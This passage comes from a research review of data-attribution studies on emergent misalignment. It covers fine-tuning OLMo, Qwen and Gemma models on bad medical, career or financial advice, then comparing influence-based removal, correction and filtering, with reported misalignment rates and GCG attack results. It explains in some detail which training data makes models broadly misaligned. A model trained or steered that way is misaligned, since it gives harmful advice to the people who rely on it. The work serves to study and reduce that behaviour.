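Paulo and colleagues mostly trained on bad advice alone, which avoided the problem of easily separated halves. They had about 6,000 wrong answers in each of three areas (cars, careers and education), and fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on one area at a time. To succeed, a ranking then had to depend on differences among harmful examples.

Another query was contrastive. The fine-tuned model answered each of the 44 questions ten times, and a judge scored how well aligned each answer was. The query combined the gradients of all the answers, weighting each by the answer's score minus the average score for that question. For example, if five answers scored 1 and five scored 7, the average would be 4, and the weights would be −3 for the low-scoring answers and 3 for the high-scoring ones. Whatever the answers have in common mostly cancels out, and a stray remark in one of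 the 440 answers has little effect.

The table shows the effect of removing 20% of the career advice.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Little change |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

All the examples are harmful, and removing a random fifth of them made almost no difference, so the changes in both directions depended on which examples were removed. Ranking examples by loss or length predicted very little. Plain gradient cosine did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so the curvature correction added little.

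Training on small subsets produced larger differences. The misalignment rate reached 60% with one choice of 5% of the data and only 20% with another. When Paulo and colleagues split the ranking into ten equal parts and trained a model on each, misalignment tended to fall from the most influential part to the least, so the scores were informative in the middle of the ranking too. Building the query from only half of the test questions gave much the same results.

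The most influential examples don't look malicious. One of the top ten advises a customer service worker to explain a career gap as undercover work for an intelligence agency, while one of the bottom ten recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Bad advice seems to matter more when it is blatant, and a language model's ratings for wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. But selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation for why some examples matter more.

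The ranking may partly measure how strongly an example teaches the narrow task of giving bad career advice, and broad misalignment may follow from that. A model trained on the least influential 20% of examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset.

The rankings were also specific to the model. Scores from a Qwen or Llama model worked less well for filtering OLMo's data than OLMo's own scores, and some pairs of models had negatively correlated scores on career and education advice. Random error is unlikely to explain this, because scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. If the rankings had depended mainly on the wording or topic of the training texts, which is the same for every model, one model's scores should have worked about as well as another's.

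### When deletion changes little

A removal test can fail even when the removed examples did teach the behaviour, because the remaining ones may be enough to teach it again. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 bad medical answers and an equal number of ordinary chats. He then chose some of the bad answers at random and either deleted them or had another model replace them with correct ones. The model trained on the original mixture gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time.

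| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad answers lowered the rate by only about two points. One reason is that Epifano kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model saw the remaining examples more often. The remaining bad answers still made up a third of the mixture, and the number the model saw during training, counting repeats, fell by only a third. The effect of deleting a quarter of the bad answers was uncertain because each condition had only three seeds.

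Correction beat deletion on a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and on risky financial advice. Correction's advantage comes partly from adding good data. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, roughly halfway between the rates for deletion and correction.

He also had a model paraphrase 10% of the bad answers while keeping the bad advice. The misalignment rate was 29.6%, slightly higher than with the original mixture, although the difference could be due to chance. If this holds up, a ranking that follows the exact wording of the bad answers would be following something that hardly affects misalignment.

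An attribution ranking was not much help in choosing which examples to correct. Epifano ranked the whole mixture, which took about 12 hours on an H100, and corrected the top 685 examples. The misalignment rate was then 25.1%, about the same as after correcting 685 random bad answers (24.8%). This comparison is a little unfair to the ranking, because the random examples were drawn only from bad answers, while the ranking covered the whole mixture and 159 of its top 685 were harmless. Correcting the 685 examples that a language-model judge rated most harmful gave a rate of 22.3% and cost only a few dollars.

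Epifano points out that attribution scores estimate the effect of deleting an example, while the useful number here is the benefit of rewriting it. The influence formula can estimate that as well. Replacing an example $z$ with a corrected version $z'$ changes the log-probability of the traced response by roughly

$$\frac{I(z',q)-I(z,q)}{n},$$

so two bad answers with equal scores can differ in how much their corrections would help. This requires writing and scoring the corrections first, which may cost more than simply training on all of them.

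Repairing a model that has already learned the bad advice doesn't seem to require tracing. When Epifano trained the misaligned model a little further on corrected versions of the bad answers, the rate fell to 2.4%. Training it instead on correct answers to other medical questions lowered the rate to 2.5%, and training it on ordinary chats lowered it to 14.9%.

Deletion may work even less well for behaviours the model had before fine-tuning. Epifano notes that Rosser and Lee's filtering mostly failed to beat random removal, and that they suspected fine-tuning had brought out the behaviours rather than taught them. The same methods did remove emergent misalignment when the source was risky financial advice mixed into ordinary chats. Epifano also cites preliminary work by Engels and Nanda on a Gemini model, where dropping a small set of prompts had almost no effect but replacing the answers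 to them removed two of three traits.

### Convincing lists and odd ones

The clearest warning against trusting a convincing list comes from Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that became more active after misaligned fine-tuning, and kept those that made a model misaligned when used to steer it. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly the text activated each of these features. This method resembles Vector Filter and uses no gradients. Nobody knows whether these particular documents were in the models' pretraining data, so they stand in for similar text.

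The top documents fitted the behaviour well, with many describing villains, domination or manipulation and others taking a mocking or cynical tone. To test whether such text could cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues turned the documents for three features into sets of up to 1,000 training pairs. In one version, a language model wrote a matching prompt and another tidied the document without changing its content. In the other, a model used the document only as inspiration for a new prompt and answer. The table shows the misalignment rates for two Gemma models trained on 1,000 pairs at the same learning rate.

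| Training pairs | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text from the traced documents | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Generated from the traced documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Generated from random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human-written text didn't reliably produce misalignment, even though it had the right themes. The generated pairs produced more, but still well below the 17% to 35% from standard misaligned datasets. The themes also contributed, since across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with pairs generated from the traced documents as with pairs generated from random ones.

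The failure of the human-written text is less clear than the table suggests, because training on it also made 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent, and incoherent answers can't count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, Gemma 2's misalignment rate was about 8.6% with the human-written text and 7.5% with the generated pairs, while Gemma 3's rates were 6.7% and 11.5%. At a lower learning rate and with 500 documents, both models stayed mostly coherent and the human-written text produced almost no misalignment, but the generated pairs had little effect at that learning rate either.

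Vetter and colleagues conclude that the structure of the answers, or something about text written by a language model, plays an important part in emergent misalignment. If so, format isn't always a distraction, and a ranking that places texts laid out like an assistant's answers near the top might be detecting part of the cause. Correcting for format could then make the ranking less useful.

An odd-looking list can still be useful. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses. They dropped the curvature correction and used only the last four blocks of the network, so that scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100s. They then removed the highest-scoring 20%.

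The removed data included failed tool calls, arithmetic word problems, and plain coding tasks. These seem to have little to do with unsafe behaviour, but models trained without the removed data were harder to attack. The success rate of GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests, fell by up to 22% compared with training on the full dataset. Reddy and colleagues report that removing this data worked better than filtering with a language-model judge, and that the models largely kept their other abilities.

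They also tested whether gradients can connect texts that share very little wording. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code, 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and harmful answers that misaligned models gave to questions unrelated to programming. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time with a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. Since both sets consist of similar code, topic and format can't explain much of the difference. The weak result for Qwen suggests that the method doesn't work equally well on every model. This test measured only how well the scores separated the two sets, and didn't involve removing examples and retraining.

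### Distractor tokens are still untested as the cause

None of these studies changed only the incidental words in a query and then compared the effects of retraining. Kowal and colleagues come closest, because they compare the ordinary influence function with Concept Influence, a method meant to ignore such words. But the two methods also differ in other ways. Concept Influence uses a persona vector that comes from many responses written to show the trait, whereas the influence function gets only a few responses as queries. Concept Influence also leaves out the layers after the one that contains the vector. Either difference could improve the ranking even if the queries had no distractor tokens.

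Their results are also weak evidence that distractors were not the main problem. Their main tests averaged the gradients of the five responses with the highest trait scores, and using one response instead made little difference. In the two-axis example, averaging three queries with unrelated asides was enough to put the harmful answer first. If asides had badly distorted the single-response rankings, averaging five responses should have improved them noticeably, unless the five had similar asides, perhaps because several answered the same question.

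The contrastive query used by Paulo and colleagues should be fairly resistant to distractors, but they didn't compare it with a non-contrastive one. Epifano refers to TAME, a method by Masud and Parvez that masks individual tokens during fine-tuning and reportedly reduces misalignment a great deal. It masks tokens in the training answers, not the query, so it doesn't settle the question either.

For a direct test, an investigator would take one malicious response that stays on its subject and make several copies, adding asides about a different topic to each, such as law, cooking or sport. The training data would need to include harmless texts on each topic, or the rankings couldn't return them. The investigator would then rank the data for the original response and for each copy, using the same model and curvature estimate.

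If distractor tokens matter, the top examples should change topic with the asides. Removing the top examples for each version and retraining would then show whether the change has practical consequences. Using 12 seeds for each of the four rankings and 12 for random removal would take 60 short fine-tuning runs. If the asides changed the lists but removing the top examples reduced malice equally well for every ranking, distractor tokens would be a problem for people who read the lists, but not for those who use them to filter data.
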